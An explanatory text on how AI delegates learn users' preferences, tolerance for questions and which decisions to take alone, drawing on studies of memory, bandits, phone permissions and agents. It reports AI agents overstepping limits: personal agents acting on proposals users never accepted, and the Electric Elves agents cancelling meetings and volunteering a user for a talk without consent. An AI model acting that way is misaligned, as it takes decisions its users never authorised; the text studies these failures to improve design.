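In the hotel example the delegate knew whether each stay went well, but often it knows only that the user didn't complain. Suppose it is 70% sure that its user wants central hotels, and that she would complain about a wrong booking 30% of the time and never about a right one. One central booking without a complaint raises its confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7), or 77%. Ten in a row raise it to 99%, if each silence is independent evidence.

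That assumption is probably false. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that she reads every confirmation and always objects to a wrong one, and a 70% chance that she never reads them. The first silence raises the delegate's confidence to 77%, but the next nine add nothing, because a user who never reads confirmations will be silent whatever it books. If a wrong booking loses 10 points and a question loses 1, a delegate that is 77% sure expects to gain about 2.3 points from an accurate answer, so it should ask. A delegate that has counted all ten silences as evidence and reached 99% expects to gain only about 0.1, so it won't ask.

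Acceptance is better evidence than silence, but for a narrower claim. If she says the central hotel was fine, the delegate learns that it was good enough, and nothing about quiet hotels. (Some users also approve things out of habit.)

In real conversations, it is hard to tell whether a user has implicitly accepted a proposal or just not taken it up. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. In a supplementary test, agents responded in much the same way in both cases.

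### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

A delegate built on a language model usually keeps its user model as text. A program extracts short notes from conversations, saves them and retrieves them for later tasks. A note such as "Prefers central hotels" doesn't show whether the user said so or the delegate guessed it after one bad hotel stay. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary memory systems store claims without their evidence, so a preference supported by many interactions looks the same as an incidental observation.

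Chen and colleagues measured the consequences of this with 160 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant offers to decline future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. She agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask her in the second, and it gets credit only if it does both.

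Across four small models and four memory systems, the best combination handled 23% of these pairs correctly. Models given the whole history instead of notes handled 3–14% correctly. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. These agents recorded 86–100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning the memory on raised the rate at which they carried out ignored proposals by 4 to 14 percentage points.

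The information can go missing at several points. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for false memories, separately tests how well systems extract notes, update them and use them in answers. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, one memory system made 46% of its errors because the notes left out how the user had reacted, and another made 55% because it failed to retrieve the relevant note. When the model had the full history, 71% of errors happened even though the evidence was available to it, and better storage can't prevent those errors.

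A model may follow a bad memory even when it has identified the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had repeatedly paired Tuesdays with doubling a weekly total. When the agent was then asked for the plain total, it identified 61 as correct but still answered 122.

Other memories are true but too broad. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. When a single stored preference was irrelevant to a request, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, and four models from 2025 or earlier did so 6–38% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 6% and GPT-5 scored 12%, so these results don't really support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at this. With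 several irrelevant preferences at once, though, GPT-5 never ignored them all, while the smallest model did so in 12% of cases and people in 75%.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which an agent applies one user's preference for quick decisions to a decision she shares with other people. To find such effects, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's settings for the same request with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of an irrelevant trait such as thrift. If important settings get worse mainly in the last case, the trait is the cause.

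An over-broad preference can also produce its own evidence. Suppose the woman wants central hotels for work, and her delegate extends this to holidays. After ten holidays, her booking history shows ten central hotels, which a model reading it later will interpret as a strong preference. The delegate should therefore mark the bookings it chose itself and not count them as her choices.

### Exploration by language models

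The evidence suggests that language models tend to settle early, so they miss some of these errors that they would discover by accident if they experimented more. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than simple programs that explore first and exploit later, on every task and with every budget of attempts. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, often committed early to a local peak and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

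Misleading descriptions make this problem worse. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the options in a bandit problem meaningful names. The models explored less, which helped when the names fitted the rewards but badly hurt performance when they didn't. A delegate always works with meaningful names. A name like "quiet family-run hotel" has associations from the training text that may be wrong for this user.

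Training can also make the problem worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems of 300 rounds. The trained models were more likely than the original ones to abandon the best option early and never return to it. These are small models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may explore better. But training can evidently raise a model's average reward without teaching it to keep exploring.

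### First answers on Android phones

Researchers measured this kind of lock-in on phones before language models. From version 6, Android asked the user the first time an app wanted a certain kind of sensitive data, such as location, and applied the answer to all the app's later requests for that data. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested this rule with 131 people who carried modified phones for 32 days on average. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The answers had no effect on the phone, so the researchers could compare each person's first answer with later ones about the same app and data.

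They also trained a classifier to predict whether the user would allow a request. It started from other people's answers and then used the user's own, along with the kind of data and whether the app was visible at the time. The errors below are medians across users, so the last column isn't an average of the two before it.

| Rule | Prompts per user | Error: users with a fixed habit | Error: users who vary by context | Error: all users |
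|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the first answer for each app and kind of data | 12 | 6.7% | 35.5% | 15.4% |
| The same, but ask again if the app's visibility differs | 16 | 7.2% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Classifier | 12 | near 0% | about 20% | 3.2% |

About half of the users (53%) allowed or refused nearly everything, so one answer worked well as a standing rule for them. The other 47% varied their answers, and their first answer was wrong for more than a third of their later decisions. The classifier misjudged these users about one time in five, although its overall error rate was only 3.2%.

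The first study couldn't show whether people would stand by a refusal that broke an app. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, tested this by having 37 people spend a week using phones that enforced their answers. Enforcing the first answer was wrong 20% of the time. A classifier running on the phone was wrong about 10% of the time, and an offline version with more computing power about 5%. So context still helped when answers had consequences, although the version people used removed only half the errors.

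In two thirds of the first-answer errors, the delegate gave an app data that the user wanted to withhold. The user can't see such an error, so it can last for years. In the other third, the delegate withheld data that she wanted to share, and she might notice that when a feature stopped working.

Almost a third of the participants didn't know their answers carried forward. Many thought they were deciding about one request or one session, but the phone saved their answer as a rule. A delegate can cause the same problem when it asks about tonight's hotel and stores the answer as a standing preference.

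### Remedies and what they cost

A delegate can store the source of each belief, and how sure it is of it, without burdening the user. Chen and colleagues added a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The agent must pass a check against this ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, agents using a DeepSeek model handled 36% of scenario pairs correctly, up from 17%, and unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9%. With a Qwen model, correct handling rose from 21% to 51% and unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

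Labels on their own seem to do less. Lu and colleagues attach the evidence, scope and current status to every note. This raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points with two different agents, compared with the same method using plain text. On longer tasks such as ordering deliveries, agents succeeded in all four attempts slightly more often with the plain notes. One likely reason labels would do less than the ledger is that they only inform what the agent does, while the ledger determines whether it acts or asks.

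Their system also rewrites the notes from the original record of interactions whenever a new request arrives. This may matter more for lock-in, because the system doesn't build on an earlier summary that may contain a misreading. But neither method produces new evidence, so a note that reads "inferred from one stay" won't change until the delegate asks or tries something else.

Posterior sampling experiments with the user's bookings instead of asking her questions. After one good central stay and one bad quiet one, a delegate that started with uniform priors on both rates would book a quiet hotel for the next trip with probability 1/6. In the example, this does her no harm on average because she prefers quiet hotels. If she preferred central ones, each experiment would leave her slightly worse off on average. The method suits decisions where mistakes do little harm and she reacts to the result.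 It doesn't work for declined invitations, which usually bring no reaction, and it would be reckless for a non-refundable holiday.

The phone data show that the choice of context matters when asking a user again. Asking again whenever the app's visibility differed didn't reduce the errors. The classifier's uncertainty was a better guide. After 12 prompts, at least one decision was still uncertain for 10 of the 131 users. The classifier's median accuracy was about 60% for those ten and 98% for the rest. In the later study, only four people received an extra prompt because of this uncertainty, and each received one.

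A delegate can therefore ask rare, well-aimed questions if its confidence is well calibrated. If it has recorded a guess as a fact, it won't see a reason to ask about it, so this remedy depends on first storing the source of each belief and the delegate's confidence in it.

Each time the delegate checks an inference with the user before reusing it, it takes some of the user's attention. Checking is most worthwhile just before the delegate turns a single observation into a rule or drops an option, as in the hotel example. The question should state what the answer will apply to, for instance "for all work trips from now on", since so many phone users misunderstood this.

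The delegate's question should also mention the option it is about to drop. If the delegate asks "Are central hotels all right for you?", the woman can truthfully say yes, and the decoy remains. If it asks whether she disliked the quiet hotel itself or only the wedding party, her answer can correct the mistake.

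## Learning how many questions each user will tolerate

The asking cost has mostly been a fixed number so far. In practice it changes with the question and the time of day. A delegate has to learn it for its own user, partly from how she reacts to questions.

### What a question costs

Besides the effort of answering and the interruption, the asking cost includes any irritation left over from earlier questions.

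Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the effort. They charge 1 unit for every question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already answered it. A language model rates each question's readability *r* from 0 to 20 and its value *v* from 0 to 10, which gives

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

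A short, one-line question from the delegate about whether a trip is for work or pleasure might score 18 and 9, giving an effort of 1.2. A rambling question about which airport is nearest to a hotel might score 10 and 2, giving an effort of 2.3. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with this measure about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding ties.

Zhang and colleagues then had eight models handle customer-service tasks for simulated users. Without a limit on questions, the agents earned a task reward of 49.4 out of 100 and placed a burden of 29.5 out of 100 on the user's attention. With a limit of one to three questions, the reward fell to 44.7 and the burden to 13.7. A user is better off with the limit if she would give up more than about 0.3 points of reward to avoid one point of burden. Zhang and colleagues note that users differ in how much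 reward they would give up, and that the agent doesn't know this in advance.

Their measure leaves out the other two parts of the burden of asking. Like the fixed penalty that Dong and colleagues used, it doesn't rise with each further question, and it is the same during a meeting as on a quiet evening. BusyBody did apply a higher penalty when its user was busy. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of phone notifications in which people felt most disrupted in the middle of a task and at work.

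A delegate could track the build-up from recent questions with a method from research on health messages. *reBandit*, a 2024 paper on an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, gives its simulated users a "dosage", a count of messages over the last six occasions that gives older messages less weight. If the weight halves with each step back, three questions in a row produce a dosage of 1.75, which falls to 0.22 after three more occasions without a question.

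*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) likewise assumes that people respond less to a repeated message and recover after a pause. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) instead gives each user a patience budget that all past actions use up. If irritation fades, the delegate can spread its questions out, but otherwise spacing them won't help and it should ask only the questions whose answers are most valuable.

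### What the user's reactions can mean

A delegate can't observe the asking cost directly. It has to infer it from signals that usually have more than one explanation.

| Signal | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She says how often it may ask | Her tolerance | She is guessing, or has only one situation in mind |
| She replies late | The question was unwelcome | She was asleep or had to think |
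| She replies curtly | She is irritated | One word was enough, or she always writes like that |
| She doesn't reply | She has had enough | She didn't see the question, or thinks the delegate knows enough |
| She complains | There are too many questions | That question was bad, or the delegate had just booked the wrong hotel |

Suppose the delegate thinks its user is equally likely to be tolerant or intolerant of questions. If tolerant users reply curtly 30% of the time and intolerant ones 60%, one curt reply raises the probability that she is intolerant from 50% to 67%. But if she was in a meeting, where both kinds of user would be curt, the reply isn't evidence about her tolerance. A delegate that doesn't record when it asked will mistake being busy for being intolerant of questions.

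Complaints are stronger evidence, but a user who complains may want better questions rather than fewer. Li and colleagues describe two studies of web search. In one, people were most satisfied when they answered a useful clarifying question. In the other, people rated a search with a poor question lower than a search with no question. A delegate that responds to complaints by asking less will also drop the good questions.

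### Predicting workload in a feeding robot

An early attempt to learn from data how much questions burden a user came from assistive robotics. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that picks up bites of food for people who can't feed themselves. For each bite, the robot can try one of six ways of skewering the food or ask the user which to use. The method, LinUCB-QG, predicts the user's workload at each moment and asks only if the risk of a bad choice is large enough to justify asking.

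The predicted workload at time *t* is

*WL*(*t*) = γ · *WL*(0) + Σ *wᵢ* · *q*(*t* − *i*) + *b*, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1

*WL*(0) is the user's workload at the start, and γ determines how much it still counts. The term *q*(*t* − *i*) describes how hard any question from *i* steps ago was, what kind of answer it needed, and what else the user was doing. The weights *wᵢ* give the effect of each of these on current workload, and *b* is a constant. Each step lasts ten seconds, and *H* is the number of steps the model includes. One equation can therefore cover the effort a question takes, when it is asked, and how the effects of several questions build up.

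To decide whether to ask, the robot estimates the chance of success for each way of skewering, with a margin of uncertainty. It asks if

(optimistic estimate for the second-best action) − (pessimistic estimate for the best action) > *w* × (predicted workload)

The left side is the worst-case gap, the most the robot could lose by choosing its favourite. Suppose the favourite has an estimated success rate of 0.7, give or take 0.2, and the runner-up 0.5, give or take 0.3. The runner-up's rate could be as high as 0.8 and the favourite's as low as 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. If *w* is 1, the robot asks when the predicted workload is 0.2, but acts alone if recent questions have raised it to 0.4.

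Banerjee and colleagues trained the workload model on answers from 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who simulated them. Each person answered a question every minute or two for about an hour and a half. Sometimes they had nothing else to do, and sometimes they were also adding numbers or transcribing a video. They rated their workload after every question.

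Remembering older questions barely improved the predictions. For people without limitations, looking back five steps instead of one lowered the median error only from 0.0507 to 0.0506, and the best model for the other group had no memory. But each period lasted only five and a half minutes, so this is weak evidence about a delegate's questions over several weeks.

In a test with 19 people, the robot picked up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and difficult to skewer. Task success was 26% higher than with a robot that never asked, and the change in workload was 47% lower than with one that always asked.

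Banerjee and colleagues learned group averages, though, not each user's tolerance. On a scale from 0 to 1, workload averaged 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for people with them. The standard deviation within each group was about seven times that difference. Some of that spread came from the changing tasks, but some probably came from differences between people, which a group average can't capture. In the final test, the only participant with a mobility limitation, who had multiple sclerosis, reported a low workload whether or not the robot asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this user is accustomed to asking for help.

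Whether the robot asked also depended heavily on the workload model. In simulation, it asked about 87% of the foods when it used the model of people without limitations and about 33% when it used the other group's model. The two models differed far more than the group averages did. Always asking lowered the workload by 0.27 under the first model and raised it by 0.50 under the second. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their models' predictions over time are not always intuitive.

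A delegate could start from a group average and correct it using its own user's reactions, which it gets only by asking her questions. It might treat an average burden of 5 per question as if it had already seen five reactions at that level. If her reactions then suggested a burden of 2, its estimate would be 3.5 after five of them and 2.6 after twenty.

### Remembering how a user wants the delegate to ask

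The delegate also has to remember what it learns about her tolerance. Li and colleagues tested this with MemPABench, an October 2026 benchmark with four simulated users based on characters from two television comedies. Each user has 99 sessions with the agent over four months, and 14 interaction preferences with separate settings for work and personal life. One of these preferences is whether the agent should guess when information is missing, ask for everything at once, or ask for one thing at a time.

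The users only react to what the agent does, much as real users would, and never name a setting. In a final round of new tasks, the agent has to choose the right setting. The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Right setting | Right at work and in personal life, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
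|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 (search of extracted notes) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS (search of extracted notes) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| One file that the agent always reads | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The agent receives the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The three search-based memories were no better than having no memory. They retrieve text that resembles the present request, which tends to show what happened and not how the user felt about it. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the memories had stored the objection, but one search returned the reminder without it, and the other two returned unrelated events. In a sample of tests, the search results contained a relevant interaction preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. A delegate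 should therefore keep what it knows about its user's tolerance in a short note that it reads every time.

With the file, the agent carried one setting over to the other context in 26.9% of the pairs where a user's work and personal settings differed. For example, one user asked the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time, and the file listed this as a general rule. With three of the four models, the agent then handled one task at a time at work too, where the user wanted all the topics together. A user who happily answers five questions about her holiday may want none during working hours, so a note on how many questions she will tolerate needs to include the context.

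Even agents that knew the right setting didn't always follow it. The two settings that require questions, either all at once or one at a time, were among the five that agents followed worst, with 60% of replies passing, compared with 95% for the other settings. When the user wanted questions, the agents mostly asked too few and guessed the answers to the rest.

Four sitcom characters are a narrow sample, and Li and colleagues had to choose 25 of the 112 settings themselves. Their benchmark also tests the form of questions more than their number. But *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, also found agents failing to ask necessary questions. Telling them to clarify before acting led them to ask more of these questions, but also more unnecessary ones. Giving them more of the user's history reduced the unnecessary questions but didn't help them notice what they still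 needed to ask.

### Training on preferences about questions

Developers can also train a model to respect limits on questions. In November 2025, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, introduced a method called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization. The agent works for simulated users whose requests leave out details, and its reward has a part for each aim:

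- Productivity: up to 1 point for completing the task.
- Proactivity: a bonus of 0.05 if every question is easy to answer, a penalty of 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and a penalty of 0.5 for each that would require the user to do extra work.
- Personalization: a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's stated preference about questions, and a penalty for ignoring it.

The last penalty depends on the user's preference. If the user wants no questions, the agent loses 1 point if it asks any, which is as much as it can earn from the task. If the user wants one question at a time, the agent loses 0.5 points each time it asks more than one at once. One simulated user wants at least three questions, and the agent loses 1 point for each one missing.

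Sun and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters to find the parts of a program that needed changing. Training raised its score for following users' preferences from 69% to 89%, but without the personalization reward, the score fell to 47%. Training an agent only to complete its task and ask easy questions can therefore make it worse at following a user's preferences about how it asks.

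The penalties also reduced the number of questions. In preliminary experiments without penalties or bonuses for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and about half were good. With penalties alone it asked 0.81, and with both it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. So a small bonus can partly offset the reduction.

The 89% doesn't quite measure tolerance, because Sun and colleagues calculated it only from tasks in which the agent asked something. An agent that correctly stayed silent for a "no questions" user got no credit. The model also improved on eight preferences that it hadn't seen in training, but those preferences concerned the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian or including a joke, and not how many to ask. Each user's preference was stated, so the agent didn't have to work it out from reactions.

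Sun and colleagues then ran a study with 33 programmers. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants found the number of questions about right 79% of the time, but they also felt they had to put in more effort. A delegate that only asks users whether it is asking too often could miss the extra effort.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users who can run out of patience. Each user wants an image but leaves up to 15 details out of the request. The assistant asks questions and then writes a full description. A patient user answers everything. An impatient one stops after *p* questions, where

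Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b*/*B*)^1.5

and *B* is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask. If *B* is 10, there is a 35% chance that the user answers no more than five.

With patient users and one question allowed per missing detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the missing details, compared with 78.2% for a model trained on patient users and 76.4% for one trained on impatient users. Training on impatient users brought no clear advantage even when the test users were impatient too. In that case, the model trained on impatient users recovered 65.9%, and the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. In this design, the assistant had little chance to adapt to a particular person, because patience was random and nothing in the request showed which users had less of it.

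Both trained models asked too few questions when they could choose when to stop. They could ask up to two questions per missing detail, but they got fewer answers than with the fixed schedule and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is probably because training always fixed the number of questions in advance, so the models never practised deciding when to stop.

In a study, 76 people chose when to stop answering a model's questions. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image from the model trained on patient users and 4.9 from the original model, and the trained model's images matched the target better. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough, so patience may depend on how useful the next question seems. A delegate that measured patience by the number of questions a user answers would instead conclude that the better questions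 had made people less patient.

The number of questions is also an incomplete measure of the burden on people. The trained model asked fewer questions, and the time per image fell from 534 to 440 seconds, but the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words. The model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

### The delegate that stops asking

A delegate that overestimates a user's tolerance for questions keeps asking, and the user's reactions soon correct it. But if it underestimates that tolerance, it stops asking and never sees the reactions that would reveal the mistake.

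Suppose each question has a benefit of 5 to the woman, counting later uses of the answer, and a burden of 2. Her delegate believes the burden is 6, so it doesn't ask, and she misses a net gain of 3 each time. If 40 such questions come up in a year, she misses a total gain of 120. The delegate ends the year with the same estimate, because nothing that happens while it stays silent contradicts that estimate.

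The delegate is completely trapped only if the estimate is higher than the value of every question. If one question has a future value of 10, the delegate will still ask it, and her friendly reply can lower the estimate. A delegate that counts future value is therefore less likely to get stuck than one that considers only the current task.

A delegate can avoid stopping its questions by mistake if it treats their burden on the user as uncertain and considers the value of learning it. Suppose a question places a burden of 2 on a tolerant user and 10 on an intolerant one. After a curt reply, the delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that its user is intolerant, so the expected burden is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8. That exceeds the question's benefit of 5, so a delegate that considers only the next question stops asking. But if the user is tolerant, stopping loses a net benefit of 120 over the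 year. Learning her true tolerance would therefore be worth 0.4 × 120 = 48 on average.

The delegate could ask the user directly how she feels about questions. Like any other question, this one reduces the expected gain by 6.8, leaving 41.2 if her answer is always right. But people may misjudge their own patience. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 7.6, because the delegate will sometimes pester an intolerant user all year.

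The delegate could instead start with three undemanding questions, such as multiple-choice questions asked on quiet evenings. Suppose each has a value of 2 and a burden of 1 for a tolerant user or 4 for an intolerant one. On average, the three questions have a combined net value of −2.4. If a tolerant user reacts badly to 20% of them and an intolerant one to 60%, the delegate should go on to the ordinary questions only if the user reacts well to all three.

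| Policy | Expected gain over the year |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 |
| Ask all 40 questions | −72 |
| Ask about her tolerance; her answer is always right | 41.2 |
| Ask about her tolerance; her answer is right 80% of the time | 7.6 |
| Start with three cheap questions | 14.5 |

With these numbers, asking directly is better if her answer is right more than about 84% of the time. The table also assumes the delegate fixes its policy after the test. If it kept watching her reactions, it could stop asking early with an intolerant user, and both approaches would do better.

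Asking the user directly also bothers her less during set-up, when she expects questions. How often the delegate may ask her things is a separate question from what it may do without asking, and she may not know the answer until she has used the delegate for a while. So the delegate could treat her first answer as an estimate and test it now and then with a question that takes little effort to answer, especially in a new context.

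Cheap tests have a risk of their own, because an annoyed user may switch the delegate off. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, analysed a platform whose users each have a hidden limit and leave for good once the platform exceeds it. One might expect the platform to start low and work upwards. They proved that, if the limit stays fixed, the best policy is to choose one level and never change it. It is the level *x* that maximizes

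*r*(*x*) × (1 − *F*(*x*))

where *r*(*x*) is the reward per period and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the user's limit is below *x*.

To see why, suppose the platform plans to send two messages a week at first and three later. A user with a limit below two leaves at either level. When any other user stays at two messages, the platform learns only that their limit is at least two. If three is the best level given that information, the platform would have done at least as well by starting with three.

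For a delegate, the reward must also include the value of everything else it does for the user. Suppose her limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 questions a week, and each question is worth 1. If the delegate provided nothing but questions, the formula would give 5 a week, with a 50% chance of losing her. If its other help is worth 6 a week, the best number of questions falls to 2, and if that help is worth 10 or more, the delegate shouldn't ask any.

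That advice is too cautious for most delegates, because it assumes that users show annoyance only by leaving. When Johari and Schmit allowed users to stay with some probability after a bad experience, the best policy was to experiment until confident enough and then settle on one level. A delegate can make users more likely to stay by offering replies such as "not now" and "don't ask me about this", which an irritated user can choose instead of switching it off. The delegate also learns from her reply whether the moment or the question bothered her.

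## Learning which decisions each user wants left to the delegate

A delegate's scope of autonomy is the set of decisions, by kind and context, that a user wants it to take without asking. The delegate has to learn this separately from how many questions the user will put up with. The woman in the example might enjoy questions about her holidays but not want her delegate to answer her sister's messages at all. Another user might hate interruptions and still insist on approving every payment.

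Even when a delegate can predict a user's choice well, it still needs to learn whether she wants to leave the decision to it. The delegate may be 98% sure which flight she would pick, and she may still want to pick it herself.

### Scope as a table

The delegate can store scope as a table, with a row for each kind of decision in each context. Each row holds a probability that the user wants the decision left to the delegate. A few rows might look like this:

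| Decision | Context | Probability that she wants it left to the delegate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant under $100 | Work | 95% | She said so in March |
| Restaurant under $100 | Friends | 60% | She approved six suggestions |
| Non-refundable flight | Any | 10% | She objected to one booking |
| Reply to family | Any | 1% | She told the delegate not to |

The table needs a column for context because a user's permission at work may not extend to her private life, and agents in MemPABench often applied a setting from one context to the other.

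In *Polite Personal Agents*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) built a table like this for calendar agents. Each entry links a situation to the help the user wants (a warning, a suggestion or an action on her behalf) and a degree of certainty. For example, if two events overlap and the user organised one of them, the agent should only warn her (certainty 0.7). A separate list records when the agent may interrupt. The agent fills in both from the user's reactions. If it warns her about a clash and she asks for another date, it records the warning as a failure, because she wanted a suggestion.

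New users may not be able to fill in the table themselves. When Schiaffino and Amandi surveyed 42 people, 40% couldn't name any situation in which they clearly preferred one kind of help. Most of these people had little experience with agents, so they probably had preferences they hadn't discovered yet.

A row can also record more than a yes or a no. *PrefIx* (2026) includes users who want to confirm every action, confirm a group of related actions once, or never be asked, as well as users with no preference. The woman might want to approve a whole itinerary but not each booking in it.

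### Thresholds that the user sets

An early design left the grant to the user and the prediction to the agent. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe agents that watched how a user handled email and meeting invitations. For each new situation, the agent looked up the most similar past ones, predicted what the user would do, and calculated its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*N*

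Here *N* is the number of past cases the agent considers, such as five. Among those similar enough to count, *n*₁ is the number in which the user took the predicted action, and *d*₁ is the distance from the new situation to the closest of them. *n*₂ and *d*₂ are the same count and distance for the cases in which she did something else. Suppose four of five past invitations are similar enough, and the woman accepted three, the closest at a distance of 0.3, and declined one at a distance of 0.6. The agent predicts that she will accept, with a confidence of (1 − 0.1/0.6) × 4/5, or about 0.67.

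The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. When the agent's confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action, and when its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking. If she sets these to 0.5 and 0.9, the agent suggests accepting an invitation when its confidence is between the two. She can set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are hard to reverse. The agent keeps a list of what it did without asking, and she can mark any entry "don't do this action again". Pattie Maes described this approach in a 1994 article, "Agents That Reduce Work and Information Overload".

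The weakness is that the user has to choose thresholds that are hard for her to interpret. The confidence isn't a probability of being right, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten actions will be correct.

High confidence also leads the agent to do more than some users want, unless they have raised the threshold. Schiaffino and Amandi compared their table with a confidence-based method modeled on Maes's 1994 article. Their agent gave the right kind of help 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the confidence-based agent. The difference was clearest when a problem came up often and the user wanted only a warning. Because the problem was frequent, the confidence-based agent had high confidence in the solution and proposed it or carried it out. Schiaffino and Amandi built the test records from preferences that 12 users had stated in interviews, so the result doesn't show how people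 would have reacted in practice.

### Learning the grant from answers

Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California, tried to learn which decisions each user wanted left to its agents. The agents, each called Friday, handled meetings, lunch orders and presentations for a research group. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains how this learning went wrong.

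Whenever a decision came up, Friday asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions on its own in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, each a series of tests on the circumstances that ends in a choice. Friday used one tree to choose the action and the other to decide whether to act alone or ask.

Early tests went well, except that Friday would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. Once the system ran around the clock, it made some costly mistakes:

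- One Friday generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give, after learning from too few examples and then running out of time.

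In two of these cases, the time limit had turned "ask me" into "act if I don't answer within five minutes", which the users had never agreed to.

The redesigned Friday considered how bad each error would be and planned several steps ahead. It could ask, postpone the meeting to give its user more time, and ask again, acting alone only if waiting had become worse than risking a mistake. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers calculated a value of 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for asking with no time limit, and 41.9 for asking first and deciding alone if no answer came. Wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling.

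Users could also set rules that no calculation could override. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required their agents to consult them if they were in their office at the meeting's start time. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user can state such a rule immediately, while an agent might need any number of interactions to learn it.

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users the agents made at least half of the postponements without asking. None of the four mistakes happened again. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for a wrong cancellation and to planning ahead. Planning ahead led Friday to choose one long postponement over many short ones and to give users more time to answer. Neither change required learning more accurately which decisions each user wanted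 left to the agent.

### What an approval is worth

Most delegates learn what they may do alone by asking permission before acting and counting approvals, rather than by asking the user directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, suggests that an agent could stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them.

An approval is stronger evidence of what the user wants when she reads requests carefully. Suppose an attentive user approves 99% of the actions she wants and 30% of those she doesn't. Each approval then multiplies the odds that she wants the action by 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, and ten approvals multiply them by 3.3¹⁰, or about 153,000. A habituated user, who mostly clicks without reading, might approve 99% of wanted actions and 90% of unwanted ones. Each of her approvals multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and ten multiply them by 2.6.

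The delegate usually doesn't know which kind of user it has, and even a small chance of habituation removes most of the evidence:

| Chance that she is habituated throughout | Ten approvals favour "wanted" by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 153,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 260 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 2.6 to 1 |

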